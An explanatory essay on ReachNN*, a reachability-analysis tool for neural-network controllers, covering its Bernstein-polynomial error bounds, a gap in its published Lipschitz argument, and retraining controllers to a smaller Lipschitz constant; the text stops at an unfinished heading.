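# ReachNN*: faster reachability analysis of neural-network controllers, and retraining them to be easier to verify

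## What ReachNN* does and the problem it addresses

ReachNN* is a tool that tries to prove that a physical system controlled by a neural network will reach a target region and stay out of unsafe ones. Five researchers from Boston University, Northwestern University and the University of Dayton presented it in October 2020 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification. It uses reachability analysis, a type of verification that computes all the states a system could get into from a region of starting points, instead of following single runs.

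A neural-network controlled system has two parts, a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical system, such as a car or a pendulum, and its state x changes continuously according to a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where u is the control input. The controller is a neural network κ that reads the state at fixed intervals and computes u = κ(x). The plant then runs with that u until the next reading.

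A small example will serve throughout. The plant has two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁

We can think of x₁ as a position and x₂ as a velocity. With u = 0, the system is a frictionless spring, and the controller acts on it through the nonlinear term u·x₂². The network has two hidden layers of twenty neurons and recomputes u every 0.2 time units. Some neurons use the ReLU activation function, max(0, y), which has a kink at zero, and others use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. The system starts with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6. The problem is to determine whether it always reaches the target region, where x₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 0.05 and 0.3.

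Simulation alone cannot rule out a bad run of this system, because the initial box holds infinitely many points and a bad run could start between two good ones. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the prototype behind the tool, plots 100 runs from random starting points, but these check only those 100 points. This is a real worry with neural networks, since even well-trained ones sometimes react wrongly to slight changes in their input, as *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) points out. Even a million runs would not be enough without a bound on how far a run can stray from its nearest simulated neighbour.

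### Proof by enclosure

The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in at that time, starting from anywhere in the initial set. An over-approximation is a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and may be larger. Xiang and Johnson show in a short lemma that an over-approximation is enough to prove safety, because if it does not touch the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set. Similarly, if the over-approximation lies wholly inside the target at some moment, every run is in the target at that moment. An over-approximation that overlaps the unsafe region does not prove the system unsafe, because the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach.

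ReachNN* checks both requirements together as a reach-avoid property, which holds if every run from the initial set reaches the target set within a time limit without entering an avoid set. The 2020 ReachNN* paper by Fan, Huang and colleagues adds the avoid set [0.3, 0.8] × [−0.1, 0.4] and a time limit of 7, or 35 control steps, to the example. The 2019 version had only the target.

In general, no algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) explains that differential equations can simulate a computer step by step, so deciding whether such a system ever enters a given region would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible. The problem remains undecidable even when the plant simply copies the control input into the new state, as Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) show in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network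 Control Systems*. They built a ReLU network whose three inputs and three outputs hold a line number and two counters. Each control step executes one instruction of a simple program, and the system reaches the target if and only if the program stops.

That construction needs an unlimited number of steps, whereas ReachNN* works up to a fixed time limit. Even with a time limit, an exact answer can be impossible to compute. The 2009 survey gives an example in which a quantity stays constant at 2⁻ᵐ if some program halts after m steps, or at 0 if the program never halts. Deciding whether the quantity equals zero, over however short a time, is again the halting problem. The difficulty over a bounded time comes from requiring an exact answer, and *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that a broad class of bounded problems becomes decidable if a small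 error δ is allowed. The worst-case running time is still exponential. Over-approximation is a related compromise in which the tool may include states the system cannot reach, so it sometimes has to answer "don't know".

### Why an interval is not enough

Good programs already existed for plants without a neural network. One of them, Flow*, divides time into short steps and computes a flowpipe for each, which is an over-approximation of the reachable set over that step. It represents flowpipes as Taylor models. A Taylor model encloses a function f on a given region using a polynomial p and an error interval I, so that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the region. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, uses the initial state and time as the polynomial's variables, so the flowpipe retains information about which starting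 point leads where.

To analyze the closed loop, Flow* needs the possible values of u. A method that takes little computation is to find the range of the network's outputs over the current set of states and have Flow* advance the plant for every u in that range. This is sound and works for any kind of network, but it loses the connection between state and control. The computation must allow for a state at one end of the box receiving the control that the network would give only at the other end.

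A one-variable example shows the damage. The system is x′ = u with the controller u = −x, a control step of 0.2, and x starting in [0.8, 0.9]. After one step the true value is x − 0.2x = 0.8x, so the set shrinks from width 0.1 to 0.08. If one knows only that u lies in [−0.9, −0.8], the new set is [0.62, 0.74], which has width 0.12. The controller pulls the runs together, but the computed set grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. After 35 steps its width is about 59, while the true width is 0.00004.

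Suppose we instead replace the interval with a polynomial plus a bounded error, u = −x + e, where e is in [−ε, ε]. Each step then changes the width from w to 0.8w + 0.4ε, so the width settles at 2ε instead of growing without bound. The tightness of the result depends on ε, which is why most of the work in ReachNN* goes into bounding the polynomial's error.

The running example behaved much like the toy. When Huang and colleagues enclosed the network's output in intervals, the flowpipes grew uncontrollably and exceeded the tolerance at 25 steps, but the proof needed 35. With a polynomial and an error bound, the flowpipes stayed tight for all 35 steps and the proof succeeded. This is a single example, chosen by the people who proposed the polynomial method. However, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule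 Inference*, saw the same thing on a mechanical benchmark with four state variables and a 300-neuron controller. Output ranges failed after 2 control steps, while their polynomial method still worked after 20. They attributed the failure to the wrapping effect, the excess that builds up when one repeatedly encloses a set in a shape that does not fit it.

### The loop and its three verdicts

The user supplies a file with the plant's equations and the reach-avoid property, a file describing the network, and, if retraining is wanted, a target for the network's Lipschitz constant (a bound on how fast its output can change per unit of change in its input). The tool then repeats the following for each control step:

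1. It encloses the current set of states in a box.
2. It approximates the network on that box by a Bernstein polynomial, which it builds from the network's values on a regular grid.
3. It bounds the difference between polynomial and network over the whole box, using the Lipschitz constant and a large number of sample points, which a graphics processor evaluates in parallel.
4. It passes the polynomial and the error bound to Flow*, which advances the flowpipe by one control step.
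5. It checks the new flowpipes against the avoid set and the target set, and takes the last one as the starting set for the next round.

Two details affect how tight the bounds are. First, the polynomial only has to fit the network on the current box, so a low degree can be enough. For a mixed ReLU-and-tanh network on the example plant, Huang and colleagues used degree 3 in each variable, which requires the network's values at only sixteen grid points, and reported an error bound of about 0.015. Second, the box serves only to build the polynomial and bound its error. Flow* evaluates the polynomial on the Taylor model of the current states, which preserves at least part of the link between state and control from one step to the next.

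The tool returns Yes, No or Unknown. Fan and colleagues define Yes to mean that the computed reachable set lies inside the target at some time within the limit, and that no computed flowpipe touches the avoid set. This is stricter than the property itself because all runs must be in the target at the same time, while the property would let them arrive at different times. A system could therefore satisfy the property and still not get a Yes, even if the computed sets were exact.

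"No" means that the tool has found an unsafe flowpipe, one that "enters the avoid set". Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a flowpipe overestimates the reachable states and can overlap the avoid set with its excess alone. In the running example, a flowpipe that only partly overlaps the avoid set counts as Unknown. This is the sound reading, since No is justified if a flowpipe lies entirely inside the avoid set. In the 2019 results, Huang and colleagues had used "No" to mean that the system had not reached the target at a given step. Two of the controllers for their sixth benchmark got a "No" at step 7, and a rival tool, Verisig, proved that both reach the target at step 10. These results are consistent because the "No" applied only to step 7.

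The tool returns Unknown when the computed set overlaps the target without lying inside it. It also stops if the flowpipes blow up and Flow* fails, which the 2019 paper also listed as Unknown. According to Fan and colleagues, the usual cause is a large over-approximation, so an Unknown often comes from the computation rather than the controller. With the avoid set added, the running example ended in Unknown, and the result changed to Yes only with a retrained controller that had a smaller Lipschitz constant.

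### Where the tool came from

The method's main selling point in 2019 was the range of networks it accepted. Its two closest competitors each relied on a special feature of one kind of activation function. Sherlock, in the closed-loop version by Dutta and colleagues, also replaced the network with a local polynomial, but it bounded the error by solving optimization problems that rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Dutta and colleagues noted that the technique extends to other activations if these are first approximated by linear pieces, but the tool at the time handled only ReLU.

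*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) had the opposite restriction, because it works for sigmoid and tanh but not for ReLU. It relies on the fact that the sigmoid, another smooth S-shaped curve, solves a simple differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). It uses this to rewrite the whole network as a hybrid system, meaning one that alternates between continuous motion and discrete jumps, then joins that system to the plant and gives the result to an existing program such as Flow*. ReLU has a kink, which rules out an equation of this sort.

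The method of Huang and colleagues, ReachNN, requires only that the network be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it has a finite Lipschitz constant. This covers networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or a mix of them, like the one in the running example. The 2019 experiments included six mixed networks, one per benchmark. Neither Sherlock nor Verisig could run on any of them, and ReachNN proved the target property for four. Because ReachNN assumes so little about the network, its error estimate is conservative and needs many samples. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their prototype was much slower than Sherlock and Verisig on the networks those tools could handle.

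Chao Huang, Jiameng Fan, Wenchao Li, Xin Chen and Qi Zhu wrote both that 2019 paper, which appeared in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, and the 2020 paper. Huang was first author in 2019, and Fan was listed first in 2020, with a note that the two contributed equally. Chen had also co-written Flow* and the Sherlock paper, so the three programs are not fully independent of one another.

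The prototype already had most of what makes ReachNN* work: the Bernstein approximation, the error estimate that adapts the number of samples to each box, and the use of Flow* for the plant. It also evaluated its samples in parallel, though not on a graphics processor. In 2020, ReachNN* moved that step to the graphics processor and built in retraining, using a method the group had published separately in 2019. A user who gets an Unknown result can ask for a new controller and have the tool analyse that one instead.

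## How the error bound is computed, and what the theory guarantees

A "Yes" result from ReachNN* is a proof only if, at every control step, the polynomial and its error bound enclose the network's output on the current box. Huang and colleagues give two ways to compute the bound, and both depend on the network's Lipschitz constant L.

### The polynomial

Take a network κ with m inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its Bernstein polynomial with degree dⱼ in the j-th input is

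B(x) = Σ κ(k₁/d₁, …, kₘ/dₘ) · ∏ⱼ C(dⱼ, kⱼ) · xⱼ^kⱼ · (1 − xⱼ)^(dⱼ − kⱼ)

The sum runs over all grid points, with each kⱼ going from 0 to dⱼ, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. At any x the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of the network's values on the grid.

For example, let κ(x) = max(0, x − ½) on [0, 1], which is a single ReLU neuron with its kink in the middle. With degree 2, the grid points are 0, ½ and 1, the network's values there are 0, 0 and ½, and the polynomial is ½x². The polynomial matches the network at both ends, but at the middle grid point it is ⅛ while the network is 0. This error of ⅛ is the largest on the interval.

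The construction uses only the network's values, not its derivatives, so it still works where the network has kinks. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for not using a Taylor expansion, which requires a differentiable function. The drawback is that the grid has (d + 1)ᵐ points if each of the m inputs has degree d. At degree 3, the 16 points of the running example become 256 with four inputs and 4,096 with six.

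### Computing L

L is any number for which |κ(x) − κ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for all x and y in the box, where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance. The tool computes such an L layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds constants and applies the activation function. The matrix multiplies distances by at most ‖W‖, its largest singular value, and the activation multiplies them by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and ¼ for sigmoid. A layer's bound is therefore ‖W‖ or ¼‖W‖, and L is the product of the layers' bounds.

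Huang and colleagues tighten this by computing the range of inputs each neuron can receive while the state is in the current box. A tanh neuron has slope 1 only at zero, and if its input always lies between 1 and 2, its slope is at most 0.42. But the layer's factor is the largest slope among its neurons, so one neuron whose range includes zero makes it 1. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative always outputs zero, so its row of the matrix drops out of the calculation.

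The product is an upper bound on the smallest valid L and can be much larger, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same pair of points as much as it can. In most networks, consecutive layers stretch most in different directions.

### The a priori bound

The first error bound requires no samples at all:

error ≤ (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · (largest box width)

Cui and Pillichshammer (2025), in *Bernstein approximation and beyond*, give a short argument for the one-variable case. If we toss a coin n times, with probability x of heads, and apply κ to the fraction of heads, the average result is exactly the Bernstein polynomial of degree n at x. The fraction of heads has variance x(1 − x)/n, so its average distance from x is at most √(x(1 − x)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). Since κ changes by at most L per unit of distance, the polynomial differs from κ(x) by at most L/(2√n).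 With several inputs, there is one coin per input and the variances add, which gives the square root in the formula. Heitzinger (2003), in *Multivariate Bernstein Polynomials*, states this version for the unit cube, and scaling back to the original box introduces the box width.

This a priori bound is usually far too large to be useful. For two inputs, a box 0.1 wide in each dimension, degree 3 and L = 9.34, it is 0.38, while the proof in the running example used an error bound of about 0.015. Reducing the a priori bound to 0.015 by raising the degree alone would require a degree of about 1,940 in each input and a grid of nearly four million points.

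The a priori bound can be loose because it assumes the worst function with the given L. Heitzinger also gives a formula for smooth functions at high degree, in which the error depends on the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the function curves. If a network is steep but almost straight, the polynomial fits it well, but the a priori bound is still large.

### The sampled bound

The tool therefore measures the error at many points and uses L only to cover the space between them. The derivation takes four steps:

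1. Cut the box, with widths w₁, …, wₘ, into p₁ × … × pₘ equal cells. At the centre c of each cell, compute the difference |P(c) − κ(c)| between the polynomial P (B scaled back to the box) and the network.
2. Any other point x in the cell is at most half a diagonal away from c. Call this distance r, so that r = ½√(Σ(wⱼ/pⱼ)²).
3. Between c and x the network's value changes by at most L·r. If the polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant, its value also changes by at most L·r.
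4. The difference at x is then at most the difference at c plus 2L·r.

Taking the worst cell gives a bound for the whole box:

error ≤ L · √(Σ(wⱼ/pⱼ)²) + (largest difference at a cell centre)

The first term is the sampling precision. The true error is at least the largest difference at the centres, because the centres are points of the box, and by the derivation it is at most that difference plus the precision. The bound therefore exceeds the true error by at most the precision, which goes to zero as the grid gets finer.

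In the single-neuron example, L is 1 and the true error is 0.125. The a priori bound is 0.354. The sampled bound is 0.201 with ten cells, 0.133 with a hundred and 0.126 with a thousand. More samples will not bring it below 0.125, because they don't change the polynomial. Reducing the true error takes a higher-degree polynomial or a smaller box.

In practice, the precision can make up most of the bound. Huang and colleagues sampled the actual error for three controllers of their second benchmark, over a box 0.2 wide in each dimension. The error was around 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks and around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network. The ReLU error was probably so small because no neuron switched on or off inside the box, which made the network linear there, and Bernstein polynomials reproduce linear functions exactly. Yet with the precision set to 0.01, the prototype reported an error bound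 of 0.0091 for this ReLU controller, and almost all of that seems to have been allowance for the space between samples.

### How many samples it takes

The user sets the precision, and the tool chooses the grid for each box separately:

pⱼ = ⌈L · wⱼ · √m / precision⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Each cell is then at most precision/(L√m) wide in every direction, which keeps the first term of the bound within the chosen precision. Huang and colleagues call this adaptive sampling because a narrow box, or one on which the network has a small L, gets fewer points. The grid within each box is uniform, so the samples do not cluster where the fit is poor.

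For two inputs, widths of 0.1 and a precision of 0.01, the numbers are:

| L | Points per side | Samples per control step |
|---|---|---|
| 9.34 | 133 | about 17,700 |
| 100 | 1,415 | about 2.0 million |
| 390 | 5,516 | about 30.4 million |

The tool repeats this at every control step, 35 times in the running example, but the box and L change from step to step.

Apart from rounding, the number of samples is proportional to (L/precision)ᵐ. Making L ten times larger or the precision ten times finer requires up to 100 times as many samples with two inputs, and up to 10,000 times as many with four. With four inputs, the number of samples in the first row of the table would be 187⁴, or 1.2 billion, and in the second row 16 trillion.

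The number of samples also depends on the widths of the box, which explains how the prototype could handle four inputs. Its four-variable benchmark starts from a box only 0.02 to 0.03 wide. With every width at 0.02, L = 9.34 and a precision of 0.01, four inputs need 38⁴ points, about 2.1 million. The dependence on width also means that looseness compounds. If the flowpipes widen, the next box is larger, so it needs more samples and the polynomial has to fit the network over a larger region. The neurons' input ranges also widen, which can raise L.

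### What a graphics processor changes

For each of the many samples, the program evaluates the network and the polynomial at the cell's centre and subtracts one value from the other. Each calculation is independent of the others, and the program combines the results at the end by taking the largest. Fan and colleagues observe that this is a "single instruction, multiple data" computation, meaning that the same operations run on many different inputs. Graphics processors are built for this kind of work, since shading an image also means doing one calculation for every pixel. ReachNN* runs the step through TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that can evaluate a network on a large batch of inputs at once.

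A graphics processor evaluates each sample faster, but the number of samples grows as before. If the hardware evaluated samples a hundred times faster, the tool could handle an L ten times as large in the same time with two inputs, but only about three times as large with four. Reducing L helps more as the number of inputs rises, which is one reason to retrain the controller.

### A gap in the proof

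Step 3 of the derivation assumed that the polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the network. Huang and colleagues justify this by citing Brown, Elliott and Paget's *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function* (1987). The published summary of that paper states the theorem for polynomials with a single degree n, which is the one-variable case. Trif's *An elementary proof of the preservation of Lipschitz constants* (2003) proves the same property for a different approximation scheme, also for functions on [0, 1], and cites the 1987 proof as a similar one. *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* (2016) gives a two-variable result, but for polynomials on a triangle, whereas ReachNN* works on boxes.

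The assumption is false on boxes with two or more inputs. The following counterexamples are not from the literature, but they are small enough to check by hand. The function max(x₁, x₂) has L = 1 on the unit square. Its values at the four corners are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. At the origin, this polynomial has slope 1 in each variable, so its slope along the diagonal is √2, or about 1.41, which exceeds L.

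The same thing happens with a small ReLU network and the tool's method of computing L. For the network 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first layer's matrix has norm √2 and the second layer's has norm √5, so the computed L is √10, about 3.16. The polynomial is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₁x₂, and its slope at the origin is √13, about 3.61.

These two examples refute the reason given for the bound. The bound itself might still hold, since a polynomial that is too steep somewhere need not be too steep where the error is largest. With three inputs, however, the bound can fail too. On the unit cube, let f(x) be the smaller of these two quantities:

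- the distance from x to the point (0, 0, ½), minus ½
- −√(x₁² + x₂²)

Both have L = 1, so f does too. Along the edge where x₁ and x₂ are zero, f dips from 0 at the ends to −½ in the middle. The degree-1 polynomial depends only on f's values at the corners and stays at 0 along this edge, so the true error is 0.5. On a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells, the largest difference at a centre is 0.315 and the precision term is 0.173. Their sum is 0.488, which is less than the true error.

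This f is not a neural network, but Huang and colleagues state the theorem for every Lipschitz function. A ReLU network can also approximate f arbitrarily closely without its slope exceeding 1, so the curved shape of f does not cause the failure. The example does not show whether the bound can fail with two inputs.

The bound can be repaired by limiting the polynomial's slope in each coordinate separately. *Three problems of Farmer and Johnson on Lipschitz summability* (2026) contains the key observation for degree 1: the polynomial's slope in any one coordinate is a weighted average of the function's rates of change along the parallel edges of the box. None of those rates exceeds L, so the slope in each coordinate is at most L. The same argument works for higher degrees, with neighbouring grid points in place of the corners. If all m coordinate slopes are at most L, the overall slope is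 at most √m·L. Using this limit in step 3 multiplies the precision term by (1 + √m)/2, which is 1.21 for two inputs, 1.37 for three and 1.5 for four. In the example on the cube, the corrected bound is 0.551, which is above 0.5. The corrected bound still converges to the true error as the grid gets finer.

Keeping the same precision after this correction would take about 1.5 times as many samples with two inputs and about five times as many with four. The published bound is valid without the correction if the computed L is at least 1.21 times the network's true L for two inputs, or 1.5 times for four. An L computed as a product over several layers will often be larger than that, but this is not guaranteed, and in the small ReLU network above the computed L is exact. The earlier Yes results are therefore probably right, although the published argument does not quite prove them.

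Other theorems describe how well Bernstein polynomials in several variables preserve smoothness. According to *Best constants for tensor products of Bernstein, Szász and Baskakov operators* (2000), the worst-case factor is between 2 and 2.5 for two variables and equals the number of variables for three or more. That result measures smoothness differently, by the largest change in a function between points at most a given distance apart, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. It therefore does not supply the factor needed here. The 2020 tool paper refers readers to the 2019 derivation for details of the error bound.

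A smaller problem is that the derivation treats the differences at the cell centres as exact, but a graphics processor computes them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result. Fan and colleagues do not discuss this. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so the rounding error should be far below a precision of 0.01 for small networks with moderate weights, but a strict proof would still have to bound it and add it to the error.

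## Retraining the controller: the method and its experiments

Retraining aims to produce a controller that behaves much like the original but has a smaller L, so that computing the error bound takes fewer samples. In 2019 the group published two ways to lower L, and ReachNN* uses the later one.

### A penalty on L

Huang and colleagues started with a simple penalty in the paper on the prototype. They tested it on an inverted pendulum on a moving cart, and wanted to prove that the cart's position would be between 2 and 4 after 25 control steps. The controller was a five-layer ReLU network with L = 874.5, and by step 10 the error bound had grown too large for the analysis to continue.

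They then sampled inputs and outputs from this network and trained a new one on them, minimizing

(average imitation error) + λ · L

where λ is a weight that the user picks. The new network had L = 14.7, kept the pendulum's motion comparable and gave much tighter flowpipes. This isn't a clean test of L, though, because the shape of the network changed as well. The original had layers of 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2 neurons, and the new one had three layers of 50.

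Later that year, in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues gave up the weighted sum because λ is hard to choose. If λ is too large, the new network stops imitating the old one, and if it is too small, L stays high. It also isn't clear from a given λ whether L could fall further without reducing accuracy.

### Combining two gradients

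Knowledge distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which here is the original controller. The student learns from randomly sampled states and the teacher's outputs for them, so the method doesn't require the teacher's training data or depend on how the teacher was trained. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly. ReachNN* also lets the user specify a different architecture.

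Training tries to reduce two quantities:

- the imitation error, which is the average of (student's output − teacher's output)² over the sampled states
- (L − target)², where L is the product of the layers' bounds and the user sets the target

Each quantity has a gradient, the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradients g_err and g_L. They agree if their dot product is positive and conflict if it is negative. The method combines them as follows:

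1. If the gradients agree, the update points along the line that bisects the angle between them.
2. If they conflict and the imitation error is above a threshold, the update is g_err with its component along g_L removed.
3. If they conflict and the imitation error is below the threshold, the update is g_L with its component along g_err removed.

The bisector depends only on the directions of the gradients. A plain average would point almost entirely along the longer gradient, which is the same problem that a badly chosen λ causes.

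To see how the conflict rules work, let g_err = (1, 0) and g_L = (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their dot product is −0.6, so they conflict. Removing the component along g_L gives

(1, 0) + 0.6 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

This update is perpendicular to g_L, so a small step leaves L almost unchanged. The imitation error falls at 64% of the rate it would if the step followed g_err. Once the error is below the threshold, the update becomes (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which lowers L and leaves the error almost unchanged.

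The method could lower both quantities here instead of giving up progress on one. The average of the two gradients, (0.2, 0.4), would do this, although it would lower each at a rate of only 0.2. Improving both is impossible only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and in that case training stops.

Prioritizing L once the error is low keeps the method from further improving an imitation that is already good enough. To keep training from getting stuck, Fan and colleagues also vary the threshold by simulated annealing, a technique that accepts random changes often at first and rarely later. When the gradients conflict, the program draws a new threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 times the user's error tolerance. It accepts the new threshold if the current error is below it, and otherwise with a probability that shrinks as training goes on. In the run they plot, L and the error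 fluctuate, often in opposite directions, but L falls over time.

### Does L matter to other tools?

Before testing the method, Fan and colleagues checked how much L affects verification. Using the plant from the running example, they trained networks with very different values of L to imitate the same optimal controller. Each of three tools then analysed three networks of a type it could handle.

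| Tool and network type | L | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 9.34 | Proved at step 30 | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 100 | Unknown at step 30 | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 390 | Unknown at step 5 | 13 hours |
| Verisig, tanh | 11.3 | Unknown at step 22 | 11.5 s |
| Verisig, tanh | 100 | Unknown at step 14 | 11.2 s |
| Verisig, tanh | 400 | Unknown at step 5 | 3.0 s |
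| Sherlock, ReLU | 8.3 | Proved at step 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock, ReLU | 50 | Proved at step 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock, ReLU | 93.6 | Proved at step 30 | 6.0 s |

The result for ReachNN is expected, since L enters its error bound directly. Verisig never uses L, yet its analysis also broke down earlier as L grew. Sherlock was unaffected, so Fan and colleagues conclude that the flowpipes blow up mainly because of how ReachNN and Verisig construct them, not because the runs spread out. That is plausible, but the three tools analysed different networks, and Sherlock's largest L was under 100 while the other two went up to about 400. Still, a small L seems to help some tools much more than others.

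### The car in the corridor

The main test of retraining used a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is its position (x, y) and its heading θ, and the controller sets the turning rate u between −1 and 1:

x′ = cos θ, y′ = sin θ, θ′ = u

The car has to drive through a corridor, get around a square obstacle and be in a target region at step 40. The original controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and L = 244.3. Fan and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million examples from an optimal controller. All their simulated runs reached the target safely, but after 13 hours ReachNN returned Unknown at step 15, where the flowpipe touched the avoid set.

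They retrained this controller twice, querying it at 100,000 states per iteration. A target of 100 produced a student with L = 100.0. ReachNN kept this student's flowpipes under control for longer, but could not get past step 34, after 13,765 seconds. A target of 0, which makes the method find the smallest L it can, produced a student with L = 13.1. ReachNN proved the reach-avoid property for this student in 4,657 seconds, or about 78 minutes.

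This is better evidence than the pendulum experiment, because both students have the same architecture as the original controller and learned from it. It also shows that a moderate reduction in L may not be enough.

Verisig could not prove the property for any of three similar tanh controllers. It returned Unknown at step 6 with L = 348.6, at step 14 with L = 150.4 and at step 18 with L = 17.1. Verisig therefore got three times as far with retraining, but still less than halfway to step 40. Fan and colleagues suggest that a larger L activates more neurons, which makes Verisig's hybrid system larger. This is doubtful because Verisig translates every neuron regardless of its input.

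### What retraining saves in ReachNN*

The 2020 tool paper applies the method to the running example with its avoid set. ReachNN* ran for 12,718 seconds on the original controller and returned Unknown. After retraining with a target L of 0, it returned Yes in 103 seconds. Fan and colleagues describe this as 123 times faster, but the 103 seconds exclude retraining. They give an average retraining time of 245 seconds and say it varies little between benchmarks. Adding that average brings the total to 348 seconds, about 37 times faster than the original run.

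The same correction matters more for the other retrained controllers in the paper:

| Controller | Original | Retrained | Retrained, plus 245 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example with avoid set | Unknown, 12,718 s | Yes, 103 s | 348 s |
| Benchmark 1, tanh | Unknown, 76 s | Yes, 70 s | 315 s |
| Benchmark 2, tanh | Unknown, 71 s | Yes, 69 s | 314 s |
| Benchmark 6, ReLU | Yes, 1,126 s | Yes, 12 s | 257 s |
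| Benchmark 6, ReLU and tanh | Yes, 1,410 s | Yes, 674 s | 919 s |

ReachNN* had already verified both original controllers of benchmark 6, so retraining could only save time. The speedup falls from 94 times to 4.4 times for the ReLU controller, and from 2.1 times to 1.5 times for the mixed one. A user who has already verified the original controller has no reason to retrain it.

In the two tanh cases, the analysis took almost as long after retraining as before, and more than four times as long with the retraining time included. But the answer changed from Unknown to Yes, which matters far more than a few extra minutes of computation. The analysis probably didn't get much faster because sampling no longer took most of the time. With two inputs and a graphics processor, most of the 70 seconds may have gone into Flow*, and a smaller L doesn't reduce the number of flowpipes it has to compute.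 Benchmark 6 has four inputs, so its sample count depends much more strongly on L.

This explanation is hard to check because the tool paper doesn't list L for any of these controllers before or after retraining. The running example may also be an unusually favourable case. ReachNN* took only 76 seconds for a mixed ReLU-and-tanh controller on the same plant in benchmark 1. An avoid set adds a check on each flowpipe but doesn't make the flowpipes harder to compute, so the controller that took 12,718 seconds was probably a different one with a much larger L.

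All five retrained controllers in the paper got a Yes. The prototype had returned Unknown for three other controllers, one for benchmark 3 and two for benchmark 5, but the paper leaves those benchmarks to an online repository for lack of space. Retraining can turn an Unknown into a Yes, but we can't tell from five selected cases how often it will.

### The proof covers only the new controller

A Yes after retraining proves nothing about the original controller. The student imitates it only on average over sampled states, so the two could differ a lot in a small region. The tolerances are also loose. Fan and colleagues set the error tolerance to 0.05 for the car and 0.4 for the running example. If the car's tolerance is a mean squared error, as their formula suggests, it allows a typical difference of 0.22 in a steering command that ranges from −1 to 1.

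Fan and colleagues observe that the retrained car turns more slowly than the original and passes closer to the square obstacle. This makes sense because a small L limits how sharply the steering can respond to a change in position. The retrained car is easier to verify, but passing closer to the obstacle leaves it less room for error if the real vehicle deviates from the model.

They reply that the retrained network is the one that will control the system, so its resemblance to the original matters less than whether the proof succeeds. I think this is right for the reach-avoid property. If clearance matters, the user can enlarge the avoid set so that the proof includes a margin. But the original controller may have had other good qualities that the property doesn't cover, such as low energy use or sensible behaviour outside the initial set. The user's only evidence that the retrained network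 keeps these qualities is the average imitation error.

Fan and colleagues also argue more broadly that designers should consider verification while building a system instead of only afterwards. If many controllers do the job about equally well, it is reasonable to choose one that a tool can verify. This argument doesn't depend on L, and they note that another measure of verifiability could replace L.

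A worst-case bound on the difference between student and teacher would extend the proof to the original controller. One could add the bound to the error interval that Flow* receives, and the flowpipes would then cover both controllers. ReachNN*'s sampling method could compute the bound, but it would have to use the teacher's L as well as the student's, which would require the heavy computation that retraining was meant to avoid.

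In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) used a statistical bound instead. Their teachers control a pendulum, a car on a hill and a cart-pole from camera images, which have too many pixels for reachability analysis. They used the two-gradient method to train small students that read the physical state directly, and verified those. In each region of starting states, they then ran teacher and student from 60 random starts and recorded the largest distance between the two runs from each start. For a new random start in the region, this distance has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 58th smallest of the 60. Widening the student's flowpipes by that 58th distance gives a result for the teacher that holds with the same probability.

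Of the small starting regions that simulation had found safe for the pendulum, this approach verified 79% with four students and 47% with one. Geng and colleagues found that lowering L usually tightened the flowpipes but could widen the gap to the teacher, so their program alternates between the two problems and splits a region when one student can't imitate the teacher well enough across it. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than a formal proof, because it applies to starts drawn at random from a fixed distribution and may not cover a rare bad start.

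A strict bound is possible but takes a lot of computation. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) compressed a network of 4.2 million parameters into one of 67,000 and proved that each output of the small network stays within 0.6 of the large one's throughout the chosen region. They split the region into boxes, enclosed the large network between linear functions on each box and compared these with the small network. The proof processed 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours and 13 minutes on a desktop computer. The network had only three inputs and modelled a physical system instead of controlling one, but the same kind of bound would fill the gap in the retraining method.

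### Was this the first such method?

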